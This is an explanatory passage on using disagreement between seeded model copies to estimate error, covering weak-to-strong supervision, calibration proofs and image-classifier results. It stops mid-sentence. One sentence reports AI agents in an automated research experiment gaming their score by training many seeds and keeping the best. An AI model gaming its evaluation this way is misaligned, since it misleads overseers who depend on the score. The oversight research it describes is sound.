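# Seed disagreement among strong students trained on the same weak labels

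## Weak labels, repeated training and the error nobody can measure directly

Seed disagreement is how often two machine-learning models give different answers to the same new inputs when they were trained on the same data with the same procedure and differ only in the random numbers drawn during training. It is an attractive substitute for the error rate because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers, and the two are often close for image classifiers trained on correct labels. The case is harder when the training labels contain mistakes and every model learns from the same ones.

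A classifier is a model that assigns each input one answer from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail. Developers build one from a training set, a collection of inputs that are each paired with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) a little at a time until its answers mostly match the labels. Developers need held-out inputs, which they keep out of the training set, to tell whether the model has learned anything general, because a large network can come close to reproducing its training labels even when they are wrong.

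Training also involves chance, because new weights start from random values and the program shuffles the training examples. A random seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so a new seed gives a slightly different model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effect on a small language model, with five training runs per arrangement. The final loss (a score for how badly the model predicts text) had a standard deviation of about 0.0082 across runs when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Either source alone produced most of the variation. This matters for language models that start from the same pretrained weights, because the seed then mainly affects the data order and any weights the developer adds. In this section, "copies" are models that share a method and a set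 of labels and differ only in seed.

### Learning from a weaker model

People often supply labels, but for some tasks they can't do so reliably. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer can reliably tell whether that code is safe to run. To study this problem with existing models, the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human.

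They first trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for some task. It then labelled a fresh set of examples, and some of these weak labels were wrong. The examples have to be fresh because the small model would mostly give back the correct labels it had learned for its own training examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels alone. The student may end up more accurate than its supervisor, because it brings knowledge from its earlier training, or it may learn to imitate the supervisor's mistakes. The set-up remains in use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion, and again treats the weak model as a stand-in for people and the strong one as a stand-in for systems that people may someday have to oversee.

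In the experiments, researchers withhold the correct labels from the student and use them at the end to grade it. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the work with open models, split its data into four sets. It trained the supervisor on the first set, with correct labels, and the student on the second, with the supervisor's labels. It used the third, also labeled by the supervisor, to decide when to stop training the student, and the fourth, with correct labels, to measure the results.

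A developer in the situation the experiment imitates would lack that last set. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there will be no true labels for tasks humans cannot evaluate. A developer who had many true labels would train on them and have little use for a weak supervisor. Grading the student against the supervisor's labels doesn't help much, because a student that reproduced all the supervisor's mistakes would get a perfect score.

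The developer still needs to know the student's error, first of all to decide when to stop training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a setting with abundant data, that a student can outdo its supervisor if training stops early. In its experiments, when training continued past that point, accuracy often fell and then levelled off near or below the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall where the gap between supervisor and student was large, with the fall sometimes starting well before the student had gone through its data once. On language tasks, using correct labels to choose when to stop recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels than training to the end did, and 10 points more than using weak labels to choose. They call this cheating, since it uses correct labels that the developer would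 not have.

Comparing training methods also requires correct labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the experiment behind Anthropic's account, in which AI agents searched for better ways to train the student and received a score, computed from correct labels, for each attempt. Some agents exploited the score by training with many seeds and keeping whichever model scored best. Without correct labels they could not have done this, but there would also have been no way to tell a good method from a bad one. Before relying on a student, people would also want to know whether it is better than its supervisor, and EleutherAI concludes that verifying this takes a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

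### Four quantities, two of them visible

Write X for a new input drawn at random, Y for its correct answer, W(X) for the supervisor's answer, and h(X) and h′(X) for the answers of two copies of the student. Then:

- True error: Err = P(h(X) ≠ Y), averaged over copies.
- Disagreement rate: Dis = P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)), averaged over pairs of copies.
- Supervisor error = P(W(X) ≠ Y).
- Misfit: Mis = P(h(X) ≠ W(X)), averaged over copies.

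Err and Dis follow the definitions in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021), which studies disagreement between networks trained on the same data set with different seeds. Misfit is one minus what Burns and colleagues call student-supervisor agreement.

Suppose the task is to judge whether ten statements are true. The answers below are invented, and bold marks a wrong one.

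| Statement | Correct answer | Supervisor | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | no | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | yes | **no** | **no** | **no** |
| 8 | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
| 9 | yes | **no** | **no** | yes |
| 10 | no | **yes** | no | **yes** |

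The supervisor is wrong on four statements, so supervisor error is 40 percent. Each copy is wrong on three, so Err is 30 percent. The copies differ from each other on statements 9 and 10, so Dis is 20 percent. Each copy differs from the supervisor on one statement (copy 1 on statement 10, copy 2 on statement 9), so Mis is 10 percent. Both of these differences correct a supervisor error, but Mis would rise by the same amount if a copy were wrong where the supervisor was right.

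In practice, the developer doesn't have the column of correct answers. They can still compute Dis and Mis, which only compare one model's answers with another's, but Err could be anything from 10 to 90 percent. Exactly one copy is wrong on each of statements 9 and 10, whatever the truth is, which adds 10 percentage points to the average error. On the other eight statements the copies agree, and they could be right on all eight or wrong on all eight.

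### From 0 to twice the error

Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, put the same point the other way round, starting from a known error. Train a network twice with two seeds and let each copy have error e. Whenever the copies give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so the inputs on which they disagree all lie among the mistakes of one copy or the other. Together those mistakes cover at most a share 2e of the inputs. This is the triangle inequality:

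0 ≤ Dis ≤ e + e = 2e.

If two copies each have error rate e, their disagreement is 0 when they make identical mistakes and 2e when they never err on the same input, which is possible only if e is at most one half. The argument gives no reason to expect any particular value in between.

When there are only two possible answers, *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) proves that the chance of both copies being wrong is exactly the average error minus half the disagreement rate. In the table, this is 30 − 10 = 20 percent, from statements 7 and 8. Dis therefore equals e only if half of each copy's mistakes coincide with the other's. If two copies with 30 percent error made their mistakes independently, they would both be wrong on 9 percent of inputs and would disagree on 42 percent, not 30.

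Agreement includes cases where both models are right and cases where both are wrong in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two models that wrongly accept 10 and 5 percent of the false claims put to them. Both models accept 0.5 percent of the false claims if their mistakes are independent, and 5 percent if their mistakes overlap as far as possible. They disagree on 14 percent of the false claims in the first case and 5 percent in the second. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, but the case with less disagreement has ten times as many shared mistakes.

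More unlabelled data cannot show whether a student does better than its weak supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that predict numbers, and constructs two worlds with the same inputs, the same labels from two weak supervisors and the same trained students, but different correct answers. The student trained on the first supervisor's labels does worse than that supervisor in one world and better in the other. Any procedure that sees no correct labels must get this comparison wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. Correct labels would settle the matter, and Li and Cai show that the missing information is small, so a developer with even a modest number of trustworthy answers is in a much better position than one with none.

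The disagreement count also has to come from new inputs. Jiang and colleagues worked with networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, and two networks that reproduce the same labels agree on the training inputs. If 20 percent of those labels are wrong, each network will be wrong on about 20 percent of the training inputs, while the disagreement rate there stays near zero.

### Calibration, by way of the weather

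Estimating error from disagreement therefore requires a further assumption. The most important one here is calibration. Jiang and colleagues prove that if it holds, expected disagreement equals expected error.

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea of calibration to weather forecasting. They quote the UK Met Office's explanation that, over a long run of days with an 80 percent chance of rain, it should rain on about 80 percent of them, so a single dry day doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. They also reproduce a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920, with 123 forecasts grouped by stated probability. On 15 occasions the forecast was between 40 and 49 percent, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53 percent, so the forecasts in that group were a little too low.

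Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a forecaster who always predicts the long-run average is perfectly calibrated. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecast of 30 percent every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

As the Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?* explains, forecasters often estimate probabilities by running one computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions and counting the runs that predict an event. If six of 24 runs predict more than 5 millimetres of rain at some place, the Met Office estimates a 25 percent chance of it. The same method works for copies of a student trained with different seeds. For one input, the vote share of an answer is the fraction of copies that choose it. If 70 of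 100 copies answer yes and the rest answer no, the vote shares are 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no.

Vote shares are calibrated when answers with a vote share of q are correct a fraction q of the time. If 70 of the 100 copies answer yes to each of 200 statements, calibration requires yes to be correct for about 140 of them. Copies that always agree produce only vote shares of 0 and 1, so they are calibrated only if they are always right. If the copies instead answer by coin toss, on a task where yes and no are equally common, every vote share is one half and the copies are calibrated even though half their answers are wrong.

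Vote shares are not automatically calibrated. The European weather centre ECMWF warns in *Consideration of Probability* that low forecast probabilities are often too low and high ones too high, which happens when the runs agree with one another more than they should. Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that checking a given set of copies for this fault requires correct answers. A developer without any must therefore have some other reason to believe the vote shares are calibrated.

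When every copy learns from the same weak supervisor, it is unclear why the rate at which copies disagree should match the rate at which they are wrong. If 70 copies out of 100 call a statement true, the 70 percent might reflect how often statements of that kind are true, how often this supervisor would call them true, or neither. The question is how the two rates compare for students trained this way, and why.

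## Image classifiers trained on correct labels: disagreement close to error

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reported that two classifiers tend to disagree about as often as each is wrong. They trained the same kind of classifier on two non-overlapping sets of examples from one collection of correctly labelled data, then tested both classifiers on the same new inputs. The two gave the same answer about as often as one of them was right, which Nakkiran and Bansal call the agreement property. They offer it as a conjecture because they saw it in many settings but could prove it only for one simple kind of classifier.

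Disagreement can lie anywhere from 0 to twice the error, so it did not have to be close to the error here. On a task with ten possible answers, two classifiers that are each right half the time would agree on only about 28 percent of inputs if they made their mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong answers. They would agree on far more than half if they tended to make the same mistakes.

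Nakkiran and Bansal found that agreement was roughly equal to accuracy for quite different kinds of classifier, even for pairs with high error. They trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. Each network received up to 25,000 training images, and they varied the number so that some pairs were accurate and others poor. They also tested kernel methods, which classify a new input by its similarity to the training examples, on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing. In some of these tests, agreement differed slightly from accuracy. Their widest test used decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions about their attributes, on 92 tasks from the UCI repository of data sets. Many of these tasks don't involve images (one is to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms by 22 attributes).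 For each task, they randomly assigned 40 percent of the examples to each of two trees and 20 percent to testing, then averaged the results over 100 such splits.

### Easy and hard inputs

One simple explanation would be that every classifier gets the easy inputs right and guesses at random on the hard ones. On an easy input, error and disagreement are both zero. On a hard input with ten possible answers, a random guess is wrong 90 percent of the time, and two random guesses differ equally often. Error and disagreement would then match on every input, and therefore on average.

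To test this explanation, Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 ResNet18 networks on random sets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and counted how many networks got each test image right. If the explanation were correct, nearly every test image would be classified correctly by either all of the networks or about 10 percent of them. The counts did not form these two clusters, and Jiang and colleagues later found the same for their own networks.

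Nakkiran and Bansal tested whether error and disagreement match on each input, as they could even if inputs don't fall into two types. They used 5,000 pairs of kernel classifiers, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for training. Averaged over the test images, the probability of a correct answer and the probability of agreement differed by only 0.008, but the average absolute difference on a single image was 0.133. The classifiers agreed much more often than they were right on some images and much less often on others, so the differences almost cancelled out.

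Nakkiran and Bansal explain this cancelling only for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. Each of its answers is therefore the correct label of some other input. Comparing two of these classifiers means comparing the labels of two similar inputs, and so does grading one of them. The labels differ equally often in both comparisons if a new input resembles its nearest training example in the same way as the nearest examples from two separate training sets resemble each other. Nakkiran and Bansal prove the agreement property under that assumption.

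### Changing only the seed

Pairs trained on separate data are of limited use for estimating error, because they require a second labelled training set, and a developer who has one could test the first classifier on it. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained both networks on the same examples, which is also closer to the situation of students with a weak supervisor, who all learn from one set of labels. One would expect such networks to disagree much less, because they can learn the same mistakes from the examples they share.

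They compared four kinds of pair:

- The networks started from different weights and saw the same images in the same order.
- They started from the same weights and saw the same images in a different order.
- They started from the same weights and saw different images, with no overlap.
- They started from different weights and also saw different images.

Jiang and colleagues ran their main experiments with ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They varied the network's width and training details such as the learning rate (how far each step changes the weights) and whether to add altered versions of the images. They stopped training when the network classified every training image correctly. For each setting, they trained a pair of networks and compared one network's error with the disagreement between the two.

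The error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement when the two networks were trained on different images, and 1 to 1.3 times when only the starting weights or the order of the images differed. In the second case, a developer who measured 20 percent disagreement would expect an error of 20 to 26 percent.

Jiang and colleagues also trained 100 networks of each kind with 10,000 training images, which gives steadier averages (all figures in percent):

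| What differs between the networks | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7 | 30.7 | 68.1 | 59.5 |
| Order of the images | 33.5 | 30.2 | 67.9 | 58.8 |
| Training images | 34.1 | 35.4 | 68.2 | 69.8 |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 | 67.9 | 69.5 |

The error hardly changes from row to row, but the disagreement does. Networks trained on the same images agreed with one another more often than networks trained on different images, but were no more accurate. As a result, disagreement between copies trained on the same images was lower than their error, by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 9 on CIFAR-100. A developer who used disagreement to estimate error would therefore think the networks somewhat more accurate than they were. The gap is still surprisingly small, given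 that nothing in the set-up obviously prevents the copies from making identical mistakes.

Disagreement also stayed close to error when the networks were inaccurate. With only 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, error rates reached 50 to 60 percent, but error was still within about 30 percent of disagreement for copies trained on the same images. Simpler networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were a clearer exception. Disagreement and error were further apart when these networks were trained on the whole collection, but became close again when Jiang and colleagues cut the training set to 2,000 images.

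To choose between training methods, a developer needs to know which has the lower error more than what the exact error is. Jiang and colleagues tested how well disagreement ranks training settings by error on CIFAR-10. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For copies that shared their training images, tau was 0.81 to 0.86 over all the settings, but only 0.58 to 0.77 when networks trained with altered images and those trained without were ranked separately. If there are no ties, those lower values mean that disagreement correctly orders 79 to 89 percent of the pairs of settings within each group. So part of the high overall score comes from the large difference that altered images make, and disagreement is less reliable for choosing between similar methods.

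### Why calibrated vote shares make the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by the calibration of vote shares. Write pₖ(x) for the vote share of answer k on input x, taken over all the networks that a training procedure could produce with different seeds. The generalization-disagreement equality is the statement

E[P(h(X) ≠ h′(X))] = E[P(h(X) ≠ Y)],

where h and h′ come from independent training runs and E is the average over such runs. In the shorter notation, Dis = Err.

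The simplest condition that guarantees this is class-wise calibration:

P(Y = k | pₖ(X) = q) = q, for every answer k and every q from 0 to 1.

This is the calibration of vote shares described earlier, but it must hold for each class separately. For example, of the images that 30 percent of copies label "cat", 30 percent must actually be cats, and likewise for every other class.

The proof is short when there are only two possible answers. Suppose that on each of 100 statements, 80 percent of the copies answer yes and 20 percent answer no, so q = 0.8.

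1. Disagreement: for any one of these statements, draw two copies at random. They disagree if the first answers yes and the second no, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or the other way round, which also has probability 0.16. The disagreement rate is 0.32. This step doesn't use the correct answers.
2. Correct answers: by calibration, yes is correct for 80 of the 100 statements and no is correct for the other 20.
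3. Error: on the 80 statements where yes is correct, 20 percent of the copies are wrong. On the 20 where no is correct, 80 percent of the copies are wrong. The average number of mistakes per copy is 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.8 = 16 + 16 = 32, so the error rate is also 0.32.

For any other q the same steps give

disagreement = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), and
error = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Every input belongs to exactly one such group, according to its vote share. Disagreement equals error within each group, so the two are also equal over all inputs.

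This also explains the cancelling that Nakkiran and Bansal observed. Disagreement is 32 percent on each of the 100 statements, but error is 20 percent on the 80 statements where yes is correct and 80 percent on the 20 where no is correct. Error is 12 points below disagreement on the first group and 48 points above it on the second, and over all 100 statements these differences sum to zero. Calibration therefore makes the two rates equal over a group of inputs with the same vote share, but it doesn't identify which of those inputs the copies get wrong.

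The theorem refers to the error of a single copy. If a developer instead took the copies' majority vote, the answer would be yes for all 100 statements and wrong for only 20. Disagreement would then overstate the vote's error by 12 points.

With more than two answers, comparing agreement with accuracy is easier. Suppose the copies split 50, 30 and 20 percent between three answers on some image. Two copies drawn at random agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. In general, the probability of agreement on an input x is the sum of pₖ(x)² over all answers k, where pₖ(x) is the vote share of answer k. An answer with vote share q therefore contributes q² to agreement. It contributes q to accuracy if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong. If answers with vote share q are correct a fraction q of the time, their average contribution to accuracy is also q². Agreement then equals accuracy,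 so disagreement equals error.

This argument never requires calibration to hold for each class separately. It is enough that it holds for all the classes taken together, which Jiang and colleagues call class-aggregated calibration:

Σₖ P(Y = k, pₖ(X) = q) = q · Σₖ P(pₖ(X) = q), for every q.

The sum on the right counts how often any answer receives a vote share of q, and the sum on the left counts how often such an answer is correct. An image on which two answers each get 40 percent of the votes counts twice. If copies predict "cat" slightly too often and "dog" slightly too rarely, the two errors can cancel out in the combined count. In the experiments, calibration was noisier for single classes than for all classes together.

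Kirsch and Gal derive the same result with a shorter argument. They point out that the disagreement rate is the error rate the copies would have if each answer were correct with probability equal to its share of the votes. The argument doesn't require separate networks. As Jiang and colleagues also remark, one could draw two answers at random from a single network's predicted probabilities and count how often they differ.

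Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) derive the equality another way in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*. They show that disagreement equals the variance of the copies' answers, and that error equals half the sum of that variance and the squared bias. Disagreement therefore equals error when variance and squared bias are equal on average.

### How far miscalibration can separate them

Real vote shares are never perfectly calibrated, so it matters how large a gap miscalibration can create between disagreement and error. Kirsch and Gal give an example. On some group of inputs, answer A is correct 70 percent of the time and B is correct 30 percent of the time, but the model chooses A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. If we treat these probabilities as vote shares, the copies disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of the inputs, the same as in the calibrated example. But their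 error is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 percent, nearly twice their disagreement.

Jiang and colleagues measure such deviations with the class-aggregated calibration error, or CACE. For each vote share q, take the fraction of answers with that vote share that are correct and find how far it is from q. Weight this distance by how often the vote share q occurs, and add up the results:

CACE = ∫ |Σₖ P(Y = k, pₖ(X) = q) − q · Σₖ P(pₖ(X) = q)| dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

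Because each input contributes one vote share for every possible answer, CACE can be larger than 1. With K answers it lies between 0 and K. Jiang and colleagues then prove that

|Dis − Err| ≤ CACE.

The proof follows the one for perfect calibration. Any gap between the two rates must come from vote shares that don't match how often the answers are correct. The exact gap is an integral like the one above, except that it keeps the sign of each deviation, so opposite deviations can cancel, and it multiplies each deviation by 1 − q. The bound drops the signs and replaces 1 − q with 1, and both changes can only make the result larger.

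In the example from Kirsch and Gal, A has a vote share of 0.2 and is correct 70 percent of the time, while B has a vote share of 0.8 and is correct 30 percent of the time. Each deviates by 0.5, so CACE is 1. Error is 0.62 and disagreement is 0.32, a gap of 0.30, so the bound holds but is quite loose.

It is loose for real networks as well. To estimate CACE, Jiang and colleagues sorted the vote shares into ten ranges and used the correct labels of the test images to check how often the answers in each range were right. The table compares the result with the actual gap between disagreement and error, with 100 networks in each row:

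| What differs between the networks | CIFAR-10 gap | CIFAR-10 CACE | CIFAR-100 gap | CIFAR-100 CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.030 | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.382 |
| Order of the images | 0.033 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.393 |
| Training images | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.135 |
| Training images and starting weights | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.130 |

CACE is three to nine times as large as the gap between disagreement and error. On CIFAR-100 with different starting weights, it guarantees only that the gap is at most about 38 percentage points, when the actual gap is less than 9, so the guarantee is too weak to be of much use. CACE is more useful as evidence that miscalibration causes the gap. On both data sets, copies that share their training images have a larger CACE and a larger gap than copies that don't. One would expect this if the explanation is right, although four conditions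 on two data sets can't establish it.

Disagreement can closely match error even when the vote shares aren't calibrated. Jiang and colleagues construct a case with two equally common groups of inputs. In group A, 10 percent of copies answer yes, and in group B, 20 percent do. The copies disagree on 18 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B, which averages to 25 percent. If yes is correct for 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, the copies are calibrated and the error is also 25 percent. If yes is instead correct for 25 percent of group A and none of group B, the error is 30 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. The average is still 25 percent, but the copies aren't calibrated in either group. A match like this could disappear if one group became more common.

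### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The equality concerns averages over many training runs, but Jiang and colleagues trained only two networks per setting in most of their experiments. The vote shares of two networks can only be 0, one half or 1, and they are badly calibrated. For CIFAR-10 networks that differed in their starting weights, the calibration error (CACE) was 0.098 with 100 networks, 0.278 with five and 0.450 with two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires calibration only of the vote shares over all possible seeds. A randomly drawn pair has the right disagreement rate on average, whatever its own calibration. The theorem doesn't explain why individual pairs stay so close to that average.

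Disagreement stays close to error in image classifiers trained on correct labels. With different starting weights on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 2.2 percentage points for the disagreement rate and 1.7 points for the error. Averaging over more pairs of classifiers gives a better estimate of the error rate. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the disagreement rate of a single pair differed from the error by 11.2 percent of the error on average, while the mean of four pairs differed by 3.4 percent. At an error of 30 percent, these differences are about three percentage points and one percentage point.

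Jiang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the small scatter. They assume that the disagreement of any two copies is at most κ times the sum of their errors, for some number κ between one half and 1. If the equality holds, then

Var(Dis) ≤ 2κ² · Var(Err) + (4κ² − 1) · Err²,

where the variances describe how much the disagreement of a pair and the error of a single copy change from run to run, and Err is the average error. At κ = ½ the second term vanishes, and disagreement varies even less than error does. But the bound weakens quickly as κ grows. With an average error of 33.7 percent and κ = 0.55, it would allow a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, roughly seven times what they observed. In the slides for their conference talk, Jiang and colleagues still list the success of a single pair as an open question.

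Jiang and colleagues also list the question of why the vote shares are calibrated at all. Other researchers had already found that averaging the outputs of several networks tends to give well-calibrated probabilities, even when each network is overconfident. Jiang and colleagues confirm that this roughly holds for vote shares too, but they don't derive it from how the networks learn.

They consider and reject one possible reason, which is that the first few steps of training largely decide how a network turns out. Two networks that see the same images in different orders will probably start with entirely different images, so changing the order would then have much the same effect as changing the images. But networks that saw the same images in the same order, and differed only in their starting weights, were calibrated about as well. Jiang and colleagues think it more promising that different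 starting weights lead networks to rely on different useful features of the images, an idea they take from work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. They leave open whether this would produce calibration, as a question for future research.

The theorem applies to any classifier and any source of randomness, so in principle it covers students of a weak supervisor. But disagreement equals the true error only if the vote shares are calibrated against the correct answers. The networks in these experiments were trained on correct labels and tested against them, whereas a weak supervisor's labels can differ from the correct answers used in the test.

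The vote shares must also be calibrated on the inputs the developer wants to know about. Copies calibrated on one collection of photographs may not be calibrated on another, and Jiang and colleagues found some large mismatches when they tested networks on pictures in a different style from the training images. After reading a draft of Kirsch and Gal's critique, they added its objection about needing correct labels as a caveat. They think one may be able to assume calibration for new images of the same kind as the training images.

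## The same classifiers on uncertain and unfamiliar images: calibration fails

Disagreement is a reliable estimate of error only if the vote shares are calibrated, and calibration can be poor even for classifiers trained on correct labels. Kirsch and Gal found that calibration got worse on the images where the copies disagreed most. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found cases in which networks tested on a new style of picture disagreed on about a quarter of the images but were wrong on at least two thirds.

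### Disagreement as predicted error

Kirsch and Gal read disagreement as the error rate the copies would have if the correct answers followed the vote shares. They call the corresponding accuracy, which equals the probability that two copies agree, the predicted accuracy. Therefore

Dis = 1 − average predicted accuracy, and
Err = 1 − average real accuracy.

So the generalization-disagreement equality means only that predicted and real accuracy are the same on average. Predicted accuracy depends on the copies alone.

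Kirsch and Gal argue that class-aggregated calibration is such a strong assumption that the theorem follows from it almost at once. It requires the vote share of the correct answer to have the same distribution over all inputs as the vote share of an answer given by a randomly chosen copy. The two shares therefore have the same average. The average of the first is the real accuracy, and the average of the second is the predicted accuracy. Kirsch and Gal's version of the theorem also shows that the calibration error CACE cannot exceed 2, however many possible answers there are.

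This is why they call the method circular. Checking calibration requires correct labels for the same inputs on which the developer wants to estimate error, and with those labels the developer could count the copies' mistakes directly. Otherwise, the developer has to check calibration on other inputs and assume it also holds on these.

### Calibration on the images that divide the copies

Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 copies of Wide-ResNet-28-10, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10. They evaluated the copies on CIFAR-10's own test set and on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken photographs of the same ten classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection.

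They sorted the test images by how much the copies disagreed on them. They started with the images that caused the least disagreement and gradually added more disputed ones, measuring error, disagreement and calibration at each step. They used three measures of calibration:

- CACE, which pools all the classes.
- A class-wise version, which adds up the deviations for each class separately.
- The expected calibration error, which considers only the answer with the most votes.

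All three got worse as disagreement rose on both test sets, and they were worse overall on CINIC-10. The error rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the gap between the two levelled off.

The theorem's guarantee weakens as the copies disagree more, because calibration worsens. A developer who finds good calibration on images that most copies agree about cannot assume it for disputed images, where an error estimate is most useful, even if they come from the same collection.

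The flat gap is better news, because when the copies disagree more on one set of images than on another, they probably also make more mistakes there. The developer would still need labels to measure the gap.

The gap between disagreement and error also stayed nearly constant while calibration got worse. This is consistent with the theory, because CACE only limits how large the gap can be. But Kirsch and Gal point out that calibration therefore doesn't explain why disagreement tracks error so well. They also rule out the simplest explanation for the curve flattening, that few images are highly disputed, since each step on CINIC-10 added about 10,000 images.

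The same behaviour appeared on ImageNet, and with networks adapted to photographs and tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, averaging the networks' predicted probabilities gave better calibration than counting their votes, but calibration still worsened as disagreement rose.

### From photographs to sketches

Jiang and colleagues ran their own tests on unfamiliar images with PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. They trained five pairs of ResNet50 networks on each style and tested them on all four. Some pairs started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Both networks in a pair learned from the same images, but in a different order and with different random alterations. In the pretrained pairs, only the last layer started from different weights.

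The table gives the results for pretrained networks tested on a style they had not been trained on, with the smallest gaps first (error and disagreement in percent):

| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Paintings | 25.6 | 25.3 | 0.11 |
| Cartoons | Photographs | 13.6 | 13.3 | 0.06 |
| Paintings | Photographs | 5.1 | 5.9 | 0.03 |
| Paintings | Sketches | 38.7 | 36.4 | 0.24 |
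| Cartoons | Sketches | 26.7 | 24.0 | 0.13 |
| Sketches | Cartoons | 30.6 | 25.6 | 0.21 |
| Photographs | Paintings | 33.2 | 26.5 | 0.29 |
| Paintings | Cartoons | 32.3 | 25.2 | 0.26 |
| Sketches | Paintings | 51.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0 | 29.1 | 0.52 |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2 | 21.0 | 1.07 |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8 | 25.0 | 0.85 |

In the first nine rows, disagreement is within about 10 percentage points of error. Jiang and colleagues name the last three rows as the exceptions. Disagreement of 25 percent goes with an error of 26 percent for networks trained on cartoons and tested on paintings, but 72 percent for networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches, so a developer who measured only disagreement could not tell the two cases apart.

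A check on familiar images would not have revealed the calibration failure. The networks trained on photographs had 2.5 percent error and 3.2 percent disagreement when tested on other photographs.

The failures occur because the networks make the same mistakes. On cartoons, the networks trained on photographs had an error rate of 67 percent, and disagreement can account for at most 21 percentage points of that. Two networks therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 46 percent of the cartoons. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) calls this share the average wrong agreement. Calculating it exactly requires correct labels.

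CACE is largest in the three failed cases, which fits the calibration explanation. But it gives no useful guarantee for the networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, because it limits the gap to 107 percentage points and no gap can exceed 100.

Pretrained networks often came closer to equality between error and disagreement than networks that started from random weights. This is surprising, because networks with the same pretrained weights might be expected to rely on the same features of an image and rarely disagree. Without pretraining, networks trained on cartoons and tested on paintings had an error of 69 percent and a disagreement of 42 percent.

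Jiang and colleagues concede that they can't say in general when calibration will be good. They defend only the narrower claim that one can perhaps assume good calibration on familiar inputs.

Kirsch and Gal partly agree, writing that one can generally hope to trust calibration only on familiar data. But their CIFAR-10 result shows that calibration also varies within a familiar collection, so the match could get worse if a developer's inputs included more disputed images than the test set did. The method is also less necessary on familiar inputs, because a developer with correctly labelled training data can set some of it aside and measure the error directly.

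### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use correct labels to measure accuracy on familiar inputs, then use disagreement to estimate how much accuracy changes on unfamiliar ones. Their method doesn't require calibration.

Their method builds on an earlier finding by John Miller and colleagues, who plotted many networks' accuracy on familiar inputs against their accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. For many pairs of data sets, the points lie close to a straight line when both axes are transformed with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. A developer who knew this line could estimate a network's accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs from its accuracy on the familiar ones, but drawing the line requires correct labels for the unfamiliar inputs.

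Baek and colleagues drew a second plot, with a point for each pair of networks that shows how often the two agree on familiar and on unfamiliar inputs. Whenever the accuracies lay on a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines had nearly the same slope a and intercept b:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on unfamiliar inputs) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar inputs) + b,
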